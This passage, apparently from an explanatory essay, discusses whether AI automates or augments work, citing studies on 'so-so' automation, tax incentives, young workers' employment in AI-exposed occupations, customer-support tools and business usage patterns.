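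Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at MIT who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, make a similar case in *Power and Progress* (2023). They want engineers to aim for "machine usefulness" rather than machine intelligence, and count Engelbart's work as an example. They especially criticize "so-so" automation, which replaces workers without making production much cheaper. If a machine costs $19 an hour and a worker costs $20, the firm saves only a dollar an hour by replacing her, while she may lose her whole income. A machine that cost $5 would save $15, enough to lower prices or pay for new jobs elsewhere.

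Taxes can make it profitable to replace a worker with a machine that costs more before tax. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25 per cent or more, but equipment and software at about 5 per cent. At those rates, a worker paid $20 an hour would cost a firm $25, while a machine that cost $21 before tax would cost about $22, so the firm would choose the machine. Taxing labour and machines at the same rate would remove that incentive.

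### What has happened to jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen tested whether the type of use matters, using records for millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. After allowing for changes that affected a whole firm, they found that since late 2022 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no comparable fall.

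To separate the two uses, they took Anthropic's records of how people used Claude for tasks from different occupations. They counted handing over a task as automation, and using Claude to learn, check or revise work as augmentation. Young people's employment fell in occupations where automation was common, but not in those where augmentation was. Brynjolfsson's theory predicts this, though it doesn't prove that AI caused the difference. The records show how people used Claude, not how employers used AI, and the occupations differ in other ways. Interest rates also rose in 2022, just as technology firms were ending a hiring boom.

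In an August 2026 update, the three economists found no widespread displacement, but estimated that employment of young people in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) had found an even smaller overall effect in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and ruled out average effects of more than 1 per cent on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared. An average this small could still hide losses among people starting their careers.

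### Can firms keep augmentation separate?

The same tool can augment workers and automate their work. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies during customer chats. It reports that agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and that beginners gained the most. This was augmentation because the agents chose whether to use each suggestion. But the system had learned from the best agents' conversations, and a later system could send the replies itself. Customer service was also among the occupations in which the payroll study found fewer young people at work.

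Augmentation can reduce employment even when people stay in charge. If a tool makes each of 100 employees 50 per cent more productive, the firm can produce the same amount with 67. It will keep all 100 only if it can sell 50 per cent more. The effect on jobs depends on how much more customers would buy at a lower price, which neither the engineer nor the manager controls.

Automating one person's skill can also augment someone else. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb give the example of taxi drivers in *The Turing Transformation* (2023). London's drivers spend years memorising its streets, and satellite navigation automated that skill. The experienced drivers lost an advantage because many other people could now drive passengers for a living without learning the map. A government that tried to discourage automation would have had to decide which group mattered more.

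Businesses already seem to use AI for automation more than individuals do. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of the business use it examined through its programming interface followed automation patterns, compared with about half of the conversations in its own app. Part of the difference comes from the interface, which businesses use to build AI into software that runs without anyone typing. But the difference also suggests that companies often prefer to leave people out of the exchange when they can specify a task in advance.

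Brynjolfsson's and Acemoglu and Johnson's proposals could still help. Taxing labour and machines equally could prevent automation that barely saves money, and public money could support tools that extend what nurses or electricians can do. But these measures would have less effect as machines became cheaper. If a machine could do the $20 worker's job for $2, a 25 per cent tax on both would mean the firm paid $25 for the worker or $2.50 for the machine. Workers could then share in the gains only if they owned part of the machines, received public payments or had other work that people still wanted them to do.
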